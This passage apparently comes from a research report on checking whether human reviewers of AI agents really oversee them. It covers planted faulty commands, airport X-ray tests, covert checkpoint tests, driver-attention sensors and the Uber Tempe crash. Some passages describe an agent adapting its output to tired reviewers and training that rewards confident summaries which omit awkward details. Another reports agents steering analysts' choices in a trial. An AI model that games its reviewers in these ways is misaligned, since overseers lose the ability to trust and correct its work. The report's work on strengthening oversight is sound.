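| Override rate over time | Falling: she has begun to give in | The agent has improved | Rejects a few harmless items |
| Requests for evidence | None at high stakes: she accepts the agent's account | The screen already shows the evidence | Asks "are you sure?" every time |
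| Interruptions | None in long automatic runs: nobody is watching | She set tight limits beforehand, so little goes wrong | Stops the agent whenever it is slow |

Mitchell and colleagues treat a drop in review time as a warning if the approval rate stays the same. But reviewers can also get faster with practice, as may have happened with the blood-pressure alert at Duke. An auditor could instead measure how long a reviewer spends on unfamiliar commands. If that time also falls, practice is a less likely explanation.

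If review time is to grow with complexity, somebody has to define complexity, and length is a poor guide. A 400-line change may only rename a variable, while a single line can switch off a login check. Anthropic's data on agents that other companies build on its models gives some cause for concern, because people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that the gap arises because approving each step becomes impractical as steps multiply and because experienced users take on more of the complex work. Anthropic's model estimated these figures from individual actions, so it could have missed reviews that took place elsewhere.

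People sometimes override an agent less often as its results improve. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Reviewers who rarely disagree with an agent may also have handed it their judgement, even if they approved nothing wrong. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code. At several points the analysts had to choose between two reasonable methods, so an audit for errors would have found nothing wrong with either choice. The researchers had randomly told the agent which method to favour. The analysts chose that method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The result is equivalent to the agent settling 72% of the choices and the analysts picking freely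 in the rest.

The trial also gives reason to doubt written justifications. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, states that 77% of the analysts later reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% credited it. If an employer asks reviewers to explain each approval, they may repeat the agent's reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. This would reveal changes of mind but may not prevent them. Analysts in the trial who had already stated a preference abandoned it in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed.

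The number of questions a reviewer asks depends partly on the agent. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and each question it asks may save the user from asking one. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a reviewer who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing, but that seems too strong as a general rule. The type of request also matters, because opening the raw data gives the reviewer information independent of the agent, whereas asking the agent to explain itself may not. Passi and Singh warn that models' accounts of their own steps can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

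The proposed measure of writing style would show whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer shows more signs of fatigue. If so, the agent may be adapting to weak oversight. But the measure needs a reliable sign of fatigue. If that sign is a shorter review time, the writing style and the apparent fatigue could be correlated only because clearer text takes less time to read.

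### When a signal becomes a target

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their monitoring measures are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Suppose the database company finds that its reviewers catch 70% of errors when they spend at least 30 seconds on a command and 20% when they spend less. It then disables the "approve" button for the first 30 seconds. Every review now lasts at least 30 seconds, but the company shouldn't expect its reviewers to catch 70% of errors. Some of the earlier reviews took longer because the reviewer had noticed something odd and stopped to investigate, as people did in the Berlin spacecraft experiment. Making reviewers wait when they have noticed nothing doesn't have the same effect.

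Reviewers will adapt to a rule against fast approvals. One who used to approve long commands in four seconds can open each command, answer an email and then come back to approve it. Her four-second approvals were good evidence that she wasn't reading, but now her log looks like that of a colleague who reads for 30 seconds, so the company has lost its easiest way of finding careless reviews.

The rule also slows careful reviewers. A reviewer who used to clear 250 routine commands a week in five seconds each now spends an extra hour and three-quarters waiting, and may spend less time on difficult commands as a result. Or she may write a rule of her own to stop the prompts from appearing. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

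A minimum time could still help some reviewers, who may read the command while they wait because they have nothing else to do. To find out whether it does, the company has to measure something the rule doesn't target, such as the share of approved commands found faulty when a second person rereads them, or the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

Developers can also train agents to win quick approval, even without intending to. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers may use approvals as a training signal. Training then favours whatever people approve most readily, which could include confident summaries and plans that leave out awkward details. Approval rates would rise and review times would fall even if the agent's work did not improve.

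Mitchell and colleagues also describe this kind of monitoring as workplace surveillance, and warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. That would give reviewers a stronger reason to make their records look good. Employers gain more by using the data to decide which approvals to recheck. If someone approves a long command in four seconds, a colleague can reread the command, and if it is sound, nothing more needs to happen. Reviewers have little reason to disguise quick approvals as long as pay and discipline don't depend on them.

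## Planted errors and simulated alarms

An organisation that plants errors can count the ones its reviewers miss, which an approval log can't show. Mitchell and colleagues recommend doing this with AI agents and call the planted errors "canaries". Schwaninger and Wales point out in *One year later* that the idea predates airport security, and they quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed radar monitors and industrial inspectors in 1964.

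### How a planted test works

Suppose the database company wants to know how many faulty commands its reviewers catch. It starts by choosing realistic faults, preferably ones that have caused trouble before, such as the rule that treats relatives at the same address as duplicates. For each fault, it writes down what is wrong and where on the screen a reviewer could see it. If the screen doesn't show the fault, a miss points to a problem with the screen rather than the reviewer.

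A program then adds 12 faulty commands to a week's 400 genuine proposals, at random times and each with a summary like the agent's own. The reviewers know that the company plants errors, but not when. The software records whether a reviewer opens each planted command, what she decides and how long she takes. It should also record her reason for any rejection, because a reviewer who rejects a command for untidy formatting hasn't found the fault.

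The planted command must never run, so the company disconnects it from the database before anyone sees it. After the reviewer decides, the software shows her that the command was a test, along with the fault if she missed it. If the company made the test by altering a genuine command, she then reviews the original.

A simulated alarm follows the same steps but tests a different skill. The company might plant a flag warning that the agent is copying the customer table to an outside address, then time how long the reviewer takes to press the stop button. This measures how she responds to a flag, while an unflagged error measures whether she finds what the automated monitor missed. The Berlin trainees who had experienced missing alarms got better at noticing unannounced faults but no better at checking diagnoses, so a company shouldn't assume that success on one kind of test carries over to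 another. A simulated alarm also has to require a real decision. If one click clears it, reviewers may learn to click by reflex, as train drivers can with vigilance buttons.

### Fictitious weapons on airport X-rays

Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which superimposes a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb on the image of a passenger's bag. An officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was projected. If so, she examines the image of the bag again with the projection removed. If not, officers search the bag or test it for traces of explosives.

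*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projected weapons shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The system added an image of a weapon to the X-rays of 2.9% of bags, within the usual range of 1% to 4%. The officers knew that the system was monitoring them. An average officer saw 345 projected weapons in six months, far more than any airport could arrange with real ones.

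The researchers tested whether the scores predicted how well officers find real weapons by comparing them with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray. Officers found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected ones, about 90% or more in the last year and a half. But officers who did well on projected weapons also did better on real ones. A score one standard deviation higher on the projected images was associated with about 46% higher odds of finding a real item, enough to raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

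An airport can therefore use the projected images to compare officers, but it shouldn't expect an officer who catches 90% of them to catch 90% of real weapons. A similar gap is likely at the database company if its planted commands are easier to spot than the agent's own mistakes.

The hit rate on projected weapons rose over the four years. Officers may have become better at finding weapons, or they may have learned to recognize the images. Each type of X-ray machine had a library of about 1,000 images, which showed every object from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them a year. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations, so the rise doesn't prove that the tests improved security.

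The system also couldn't measure false alarms. Officers reject many ordinary bags for good reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid, and the system only counted the rejections. An officer who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect hit rate. Some airports instead insert complete images of bags, including harmless ones, which lets them measure both rates. The database company could do the same by planting a few commands that look odd but are sound.

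### Covert tests of the whole checkpoint

Projecting an image of a weapon onto a screen tests only the officer watching that screen. Carrying a real or simulated weapon through a checkpoint also tests the machine, the procedures, the pat-down and the search by hand. In *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), the inspector general's office of the US Department of Homeland Security reported that all four of its covert tests since 2014 had found vulnerabilities.

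When a covert test covers a whole process, its failures are harder to explain. The 2014 test of checked-baggage screening found failures by both people and equipment, but the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had no process for working out why equipment had failed. The agency had spent $540 million on baggage-screening equipment and $11 million on training since 2009, and the tests showed no improvement. An organisation that tests an AI agent's whole chain of review needs to record whether the monitor failed to flag the planted error, the screen failed to display it or the reviewer failed to recognise it. *TSA Covert Testing* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a similar tool that TSA's testers have since adopted to record the task an officer failed, the step within the task and the cause.

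Organisations can also run tests and ignore the results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that nearly 14% of American airports sent TSA headquarters no data on projected weapons in the 2013 fiscal year. In some cases the agency had switched the projections off because the software didn't work with new X-ray machines. Headquarters used the data it received to update the image library, but had not looked for national trends in officers' performance.

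CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which the department restricted a key finding from the inspector general's latest covert tests to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. Nearly five months after the inspector general issued the report, TSA had not given the formal response that federal law requires within 90 days. Test results are also a form of available oversight, and they can improve security only if someone who can fix the problem reads them.

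### When staff recognise the test

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting flaws in AI developers' work to test their human reviewers, and cites the proficiency testing of American clinical laboratories as a precedent. Laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions. Staff usually know which samples are tests, because these arrive from the testing organisation. The rules require them to treat the samples like any others, but this is hard to enforce when a laboratory could lose its licence to operate because of a poor score.

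In *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone tested 13 laboratories without the staff knowing. They sent prepared urine samples through methadone clinics, disguised as patients' samples. Some laboratories missed every sample containing certain drugs. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests than with routine ones.

TSA had the same problem with its covert tests. Local staff ran about 6,500 a year, using volunteers to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 a contractor ran the same tests at 40 airports, and officers did worse than they had when local staff ran them. The agency concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high and that the airports had struggled to keep the tests secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers whom officers wouldn't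 recognize, and one small airport resorted to new employees, the National Guard and FBI staff.

If reviewers recognise a test, it measures what they can do when they try, which is closer to available than to exercised oversight. A bad result is still useful, because a reviewer who misses a fault she knows is there probably lacks the skill or the information to find it. If she catches it, the company has learned little about how she reviews on an ordinary day. Pistillo and colleagues expect planted tests to overstate real detection because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

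TSA's remedies show how much effort it takes to keep tests secret. The agency told airports to vary the time and date of tests and to stop recruiting testers from the airport they were testing. According to GAO, a separate inspection team goes further. It tells the airport's security director only shortly before it starts, tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, because it can't stop word from spreading. It also discards results from officers who have already been tested with the same item.

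These measures may have worked better for some tests than for others. In fiscal years 2017 and 2018, the results of local and headquarters teams were close enough to meet TSA's standard for checked baggage tests but not for checkpoint tests. This may be because checkpoint officers see the tester's face, while officers who screen checked baggage see only the bag. Reviewers at the database company would never meet a tester, but they could warn each other in a group chat, so the company could send them all the same planted command on the same morning and then stop using it.

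### Rare errors are easier to miss

Planted errors also change the work they measure, because they make errors more common. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare items more often the prevalence effect.

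In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers raised their criterion for reporting a target when targets were rare, while their sensitivity stayed the same. An ideal observer would also do this to some extent, but it is dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. The researchers' first attempts to get people to use a better criterion failed, but a short burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. People then kept a good criterion for a while after targets became rare again.

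Suppose 0.5% of the database agent's commands are faulty, or two a week. With 12 planted errors added, 14 of the 412 commands the reviewer sees are faulty, almost seven times the natural rate. If she responds like Wolfe's volunteers, she will catch a larger share of the errors, both planted and real, than she would at the natural rate.

This is a benefit as long as the tests continue. Buser and colleagues list it as one purpose of projecting weapons, along with motivating officers through feedback. But a company that runs tests for a month and then stops can't assume that the month's hit rate still applies. If the reviewer who catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of sound commands during the tests raises her criterion by half a standard deviation after they end, she will catch only 57% of errors, though her false alarms will also fall, to 1.6%.

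The simplest solution is to keep planting errors permanently, so that the measured catch rate reflects normal working conditions. A company could also randomly assign reviewers different rates of planted errors to see how much the frequency affects what they catch.

Frequent simulated alarms can lead people to dismiss a real threat. When an officer finds a bag suspicious and the system shows a message that it contains no projected image, whatever made the officer suspicious is really in the bag. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who meet weapons only as projections may take this message to mean that the bag is safe. They recommend frequent covert tests so that officers expect real threats too. A reviewer who has seen a hundred planted commands and no real disaster could make the same mistake, and would need to hear about real errors that her colleagues have caught.

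### A fault that nobody planted

Some errors are too dangerous to plant. No child-protection agency should show its staff false information about real children to see whether they notice, but staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were shown such information by accident.

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call worker decides whether to have the family investigated. A statistical tool helps by calculating a risk score from administrative records. Because of a technical fault, the tool used wrong inputs for some families and displayed scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) works out what the scores should have been and compares them with those the workers saw.

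Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. They didn't have to rely on the score alone, because they also had the caller's account and could look at the family's records. The result is encouraging after the Berlin experiments, in which many people followed a wrong diagnosis that they could have checked.

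Unlike a planted error, the accident tested workers on real cases, and nobody could have behaved differently because they suspected a test. But it doesn't provide a hit rate, because the workers' job was to decide about families, not to report faulty scores, and they could have decided soundly without realising that the score was wrong. The corrected score is also only the tool's intended estimate, which may be wrong about the danger to a child. And a score based on the wrong inputs may conflict with a family's file more obviously than the tool's ordinary mistakes do.

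Other organisations could learn from their own accidents. If the database company discovers that its agent ran for two weeks with a broken rule, it can list the affected commands and check which ones the reviewers rejected. The errors have already happened, so the company only needs to spend time looking.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors. Her hit rate is 80%, but with so few errors, luck has a large effect. A 95% confidence interval, the usual way to show this uncertainty, runs from about 58% to 92%. She could be missing two errors in five or fewer than one in ten. Planting more errors narrows the range, though slowly:

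| Planted | Caught | 95% interval for the hit rate | Time needed at 12 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 2 weeks |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 8 weeks |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% | 33 weeks |

It takes even more patience to show that somebody almost never misses. If a reviewer misses 5% of errors, the probability that she catches n in a row is

0.95ⁿ

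A reviewer who misses 5% of errors has a 0.95^n chance of catching n planted errors in a row, which falls below 5% when n reaches 59. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer's miss rate is under 5%, a company therefore has to plant 59 errors, and she has to catch them all. If she misses one, the company has to plant 93 in total, and she has to catch all the others. Even a good reviewer who misses only 2% of errors would fail the 59-error test about 70% of the time.

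Pooling results across reviewers is quicker. If ten reviewers each see six planted errors in half a week, the 60 results are enough to judge the team. Six are too few to judge one reviewer, because someone who misses a fifth of errors still has a 26% chance of catching all six.

Comparing individuals raises a further question, which Buser and colleagues studied at the airport. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that comes from real differences between officers and not from chance. It rises with the number of tests in a predictable way:

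new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the current reliability and k is the factor by which the number of tests per officer is multiplied. If the reliability is 0.7, giving each officer four times as many tests would raise it to about 0.9. Psychologists consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, if the result has consequences for the person.

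At the start of the study, measuring an officer's hit rate with a reliability of 0.7 took 93 projected weapons, and a reliability of 0.9 took 357. Four years later, it took 189 and 728. The numbers rose because most officers were catching nearly all the projected weapons, which left few real differences between officers to detect, and not because the projections had become noisier. In the last six months, 82% of officers saw too few projections for a reliability of 0.8, and none saw enough for 0.9. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

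By these standards, the database company would have to be careful about judging individuals at all. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed canary could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break is a small disruption and may be worth giving after one miss. But a reviewer who catches 80% of errors will miss two or three of the 12 she sees every week, so retraining her after each miss would mean retraining her constantly.

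### Which faults to plant

A hit rate depends on what the organisation plants, so a manager can get a good figure by planting easy faults. At the airport, the quality-control team rated how complex each covert test was. According to the researchers' model, an average officer at the main checkpoints would find a gun in about 82% of the simplest tests, 61% of the intermediate ones and 35% of the most complex. The silent defects in the coding study varied just as much in difficulty.

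Planted faults can also be unintentionally unrepresentative. In fiscal year 2017, TSA's main testing programme used 30 scenarios, only one of which involved the faster lanes for pre-approved passengers, although the agency's risk assessment listed 20 ways to attack through those lanes. The staff who chose the scenarios told GAO that they relied mainly on professional judgement about which procedures officers tended to get wrong. That is a reasonable way to find weak officers, but it is a poor test of whether the checkpoint would stop a likely attack.

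Making planted images realistic is a separate difficulty. Buser and colleagues cite research in which officers considered about a third of projected images unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. An officer who spots a blurred edge has noticed a sign of the software rather than the gun. Planted commands could be recognizable in the same way if a person writes them and the agent writes everything else.

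*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of threat images that represents the items officers need to find, and taking account of each item's difficulty, its angle and the clutter around it. For an AI agent, the best material is probably its own past mistakes, with the names and dates changed. The company can match the mix of faults to its incident records, add a few rare but disastrous ones, and report those separately. It should also keep some faults of fixed difficulty in use, because replacing easy faults with harder ones will lower the hit rate even if the reviewers are as good as before.

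A library of planted errors can't include kinds of error that nobody has thought of, so reviewers could catch every planted error while approving these other errors every day. An outsider who rereads a sample of approved commands can find new kinds of error, which the company can add to the library.

### Workload, trust and escaped faults

Planted errors take time from reviewers who may have little to spare. Twelve extra commands a week is only 3% more items, but a reviewer who investigates each for five minutes loses an hour. If her accuracy falls when she has too much to read, as in Turan's simulation, the tests could cause her to miss real errors. But if the company suspended the tests whenever the queue was long, it would never learn how its reviewers perform under pressure. It would be better to keep the tests and stop asking for approval of commands that don't need it. Removing 12 harmless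 prompts a week would keep the number of items the same.

Some reviewers will feel that their employer is trying to trick them. They have more reason to if their pay depends on the results, as at some airports that reward or penalise officers for how well they spot projected images of weapons. The company can reduce the resentment by announcing the programme, explaining how it will use the results and letting reviewers see their own. It should also fix any mistakes of its own that the tests reveal. If eight reviewers out of ten miss the same fault, the cause is more likely to be the screen or the training than carelessness.

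A reviewer who knows that some alarms are simulated may mistake a real one for a drill and respond late. Reviewers therefore have to treat every alarm as real, and nobody should tell them that an alarm was simulated until they have responded. The company also has to keep simulated alarms few enough that they don't add to the alert fatigue they are supposed to detect.

The most serious objection is that a planted fault could do real damage. A projected gun is only an image on a screen, but a planted deletion command looks exactly like a real one, and a test is most likely to go wrong when the reviewer approves it. The safest design uses more than one safeguard and doesn't rely on the reviewer. The command can name a table that exists only in a test copy of the database, and the live database can separately refuse any command on a list of planted ones. At the end of each day, someone other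 than the tester checks that every item on the list has been withdrawn.

Planted faults in program code are harder to contain, because a colleague or another agent may copy the code before the test ends. The company can avoid this by planting them in a separate copy of the project, though reviewers may then realise that the work isn't live. Where even a brief error could harm someone, as with the hotline in Allegheny County, an organisation can have staff review closed cases with known faults. Staff will know that this is an exercise, so the result will show whether they can catch the faults, but not whether they do so on an ordinary day.

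## Attention sensors and crash investigations in cars and trains

Planted errors test a reviewer a few times a week, whereas railways and carmakers have tried to check continuously whether the person supervising a machine is paying attention at all. Some systems require a train driver to press a button in response to alerts, some measure the force of a car driver's hands on the steering wheel, and some use a camera to follow the driver's head and eyes. All three methods record something attentive people usually do, but crash investigators have found that inattentive people can do the same things, sometimes without knowing it.

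### The train driver's button

A vigilance device stops a train if its driver does nothing for too long. On the iron-ore locomotives that the mining company BHP runs near Port Hedland in Western Australia, the device has a 90-second timer. A light flashes after 70 seconds, a tone starts after 75 and gets louder, and the emergency brake comes on at 90. The driver resets the timer by pressing a button or using a control such as the throttle, brake or horn.

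Before dawn on 2 March 2024, one of these trains ran into the back of another that had stopped ahead of it. ATSB's *Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (2024), the report of Australia's transport accident investigator, lists four alerts that the driver answered on the way:

| Time of button press | Seconds on the timer | Distance to the train ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4:33:28 | 80 | 543 m |
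| 4:34:49 | 78 | 472 m |
| 4:36:08 | 79 | 304 m |
| 4:37:28 | 80 | 47 m |

The trains collided at 12 km/h, 14 seconds after the last press. The driver, who was unhurt, remembered moving the throttle to its first notch but had no memory of hearing or answering any of the alerts.

The ATSB concluded that the driver's alertness had probably fallen, possibly because of a microsleep, which lasts less than 15 seconds. The driver was on a fourth consecutive night shift and had spent much of it waiting in a stationary cab. After two spider bites at the company's accommodation, they had been sleeping with the light on and waking to spray the room with insecticide. They rated their recent sleep at 1 out of 10, yet reported feeling wide awake before the crash and hadn't considered filling in a fatigue assessment. The driver judged their own alertness poorly, like the programmers who felt confident about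 code they had not properly checked.

The device worked as designed, but pressing the button by reflex was more dangerous than not pressing it at all. If the driver had ignored the third alert, the emergency brake would have come on 11 seconds later, with more than 250 metres to spare. Ignoring only the fourth alert would have left about 13 metres, probably too little for a loaded train 1.4 km long.

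A vigilance button can detect that a driver has left the cab or lost consciousness, but it is much worse at detecting drowsiness or distraction. The ATSB's investigation of a 2019 collision found that drivers can get used to the alerts and answer them without conscious thought. The device can also miss a short lapse, because a driver could fall asleep and wake up again during the 70 seconds before the light flashes. New Zealand's accident investigator, TAIC, recommended that the operator Tranz Rail change its device to protect better against microsleeps, and the company accepted.

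The timing of the presses may be more informative than the presses themselves. About an hour before the crash, the driver answered an alert at 74 seconds, after the light but before the tone. The next eight presses, none of which the driver remembered, came between 78 and 81 seconds. One early press doesn't establish what was normal for this driver, but a device that tracked response times might detect such a change sooner than one that only checks for a response.

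BHP proposed making the intervals between alerts random and requiring different inputs for consecutive alerts, to prevent "muscle memory". Requiring different inputs seems more promising. All eight late presses came three to six seconds after the tone started, so the driver was probably reacting to the sound and could have done the same if the alerts had come at random intervals.

### Hands on the steering wheel

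Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. For years, Tesla checked for this mainly by sensing the slight turning force, or torque, of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If the car detected no hands, it showed a warning, then sounded a chime. Drivers who kept ignoring the warnings could "strike out" and lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive, as the US road-safety regulator NHTSA noted when it closed an early investigation without finding a pattern of defects.

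Some drivers tricked the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. InsideEVs, a trade publication, reports that in older Teslas an orange jammed into the wheel could put enough pressure on it to pass for a hand. But drivers who followed the rules also crashed. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, drivers could have seen the scene an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, every car had detected hands on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash. Nine of the 11 drivers got no attention warning until the last minute before the crash, and four of those nine got none after they last switched Autopilot on.

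Torque sensing therefore detects a hand, or something that pulls on the wheel like one. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while daydreaming or reading a message, and the car will count this as supervision. A better sensor could distinguish the orange from a hand, but it wouldn't help when a driver has both hands on the wheel and isn't paying attention.

NHTSA's later analysis, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), covered many more crashes. In 109 crashes where the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of these, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it, including 19 with ten seconds or more. In 82% of the crashes where investigators could establish the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers crashed "despite fulfilling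 Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria".

In Tesla's cars, turning the wheel too hard switched off the automatic steering but could leave the speed control running. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) attributes 111 crashes to drivers who apparently did this by accident. Other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA warned that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. A compulsory report after every override can similarly discourage a reviewer from rejecting anything.

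In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot, over two million of them, to improve the warnings and make it clearer which features were on. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April and opened another into whether the remedy worked.

### Cameras that follow the eyes

A camera aimed at the driver's face can estimate where the head and eyes are pointing, which is a more direct sign of attention than a hand on the wheel. It also allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, permits this on some roads while a camera checks that the driver is watching.

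In early 2024, two Ford cars in hands-free partial automation mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and makes recommendations but can't set rules, examined both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Neither driver braked or steered. In both cases, the driver of a car just ahead had seen the obstacle and swerved around it.

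In the first crash, in San Antonio, the Ford's driver kept looking away from the road at the infotainment system. The camera system timed each long look away, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. If such a system gave a warning after five seconds, a driver who repeatedly looked away for four seconds and back for half a second would never hear it, though she would spend 89% of her time not watching the road. A system that added up the time she looked away over the past half-minute would detect this. NTSB concluded that driver-monitoring systems need to assess glances over longer periods.

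In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by drugs or alcohol, was speeding through a work zone and had probably been using her phone. NTSB found that Ford's system couldn't distinguish between watching the road and looking at something held in front of it, so she could have used a phone held there without getting a warning. Even a perfect gaze tracker would not have solved the problem of impairment, since an impaired driver can stare straight ahead. US law requires NHTSA to mandate technology to prevent impaired driving in new passenger cars, but the agency missed the deadline.

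Drivers may adapt to a sensor without trying to cheat it. Someone who dislikes warnings may learn to glance up just before one is due, or find that holding a phone on top of the steering wheel triggers fewer warnings than holding it in her lap. Neither crash investigation shows that the driver had learned such a habit. To find out how common such habits are, researchers would have to follow drivers from their first weeks with a camera and see whether their glances change to suit its warning timer.

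In March 2026, the NTSB said the US urgently needed standard performance requirements for driver monitoring. It noted that two car safety rating organisations, the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) and the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, already had stricter tests. Ratings put pressure on manufacturers through buyers, but a manufacturer can still sell a car that scores badly.

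People may also object to a camera or sensor pointed at their faces all day. After a tram derailment killed seven people in Croydon, south London, in 2016, investigators concluded that the driver had probably lost awareness and recommended that the operator look into technology to monitor alertness. Rail Engineer reports that the drivers' union called a strike when the operator tried to introduce an infra-red device. The law may also limit such monitoring, and employers need staff to accept the sensor if they want useful data.

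### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the automated system failed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a television show was streaming on the operator's phone throughout the drive.

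The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian, because it did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each change made it discard the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before braking, to avoid violent stops for false alarms, and it did not alert the operator during that second. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking, so the operator was the main safeguard, but the car sounded its first warning only 0.2 seconds before impact.

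Uber had fitted a camera that faced the operator, and investigators used its recording to reconstruct where she looked. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time, almost 11 minutes, looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, for up to 6.9 seconds at a time, so a system that gave an alert after seven seconds would not have given one in that period. She last looked down about six seconds before the car hit the woman, looked up with one second left and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding.

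The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators record unusual events. The tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it for the last 19 minutes. Without the log and the video, investigators might have struggled to disprove her account.

The operator had a clear view, working brakes and at least three weeks of training, which included practice with jaywalking pedestrians. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. She exercised little of the oversight available to her.

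Uber's managers did the same with their oversight of her. The company banned phone use at the wheel, could dismiss people for it and had camera recordings to enforce the ban. Uber told investigators that managers spot-checked the video at random, but acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Supervisors also said they rarely reviewed the recordings. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever watched hers. She had a clean disciplinary record and a performance award for late 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

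The checks that did take place caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy over 11 months, which gave managers reason to check more often. Nine of the operators received more training and nine lost their jobs. But Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation. It couldn't tell whether managers had found the 18 offenders in 20 checks or in 2,000, so it couldn't estimate how common phone use was.

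Checking her final drive would have taken a manager very little time. If someone had looked at ten random moments when the car was moving, the chance of seeing her look down at least once was

1 − 0.66¹⁰ ≈ 98%

A single downward glance proves little, because operators had to use the tablet and the phone was out of the camera's view. But a manager who saw her looking down in three or four frames out of ten would have had good reason to watch the whole video. Nobody knows whether her earlier drives were similar, so we can't be sure that spot checks would have prevented the crash.

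About five months earlier, Uber had also removed the second person from each car, whose main job was to record unusual events on a laptop. That person could also watch the road and would probably have noticed the operator watching a television show. Uber made the change to put more cars on the road and gave the recording task to the remaining operator. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the demands on the operator while removing a safeguard.

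The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's ineffective supervision as a contributing factor. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds and sent the video to a supervisor. The supervisor no longer had to decide when to check, but someone still had to watch the video.

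### What crash reports leave out

Investigators study the cases in which every safeguard failed, so a useful sensor can look worthless. Suppose drivers lose concentration 1,000 times, a sensor detects 900 of these lapses in time to bring their attention back, and ten of the other 100 end in a crash. Investigators will find that the driver had met the sensor's requirements in all ten crashes. The finding that all 11 Tesla drivers had their hands on the wheel is therefore compatible with a sensor that catches 90% of lapses and with one that does nothing.

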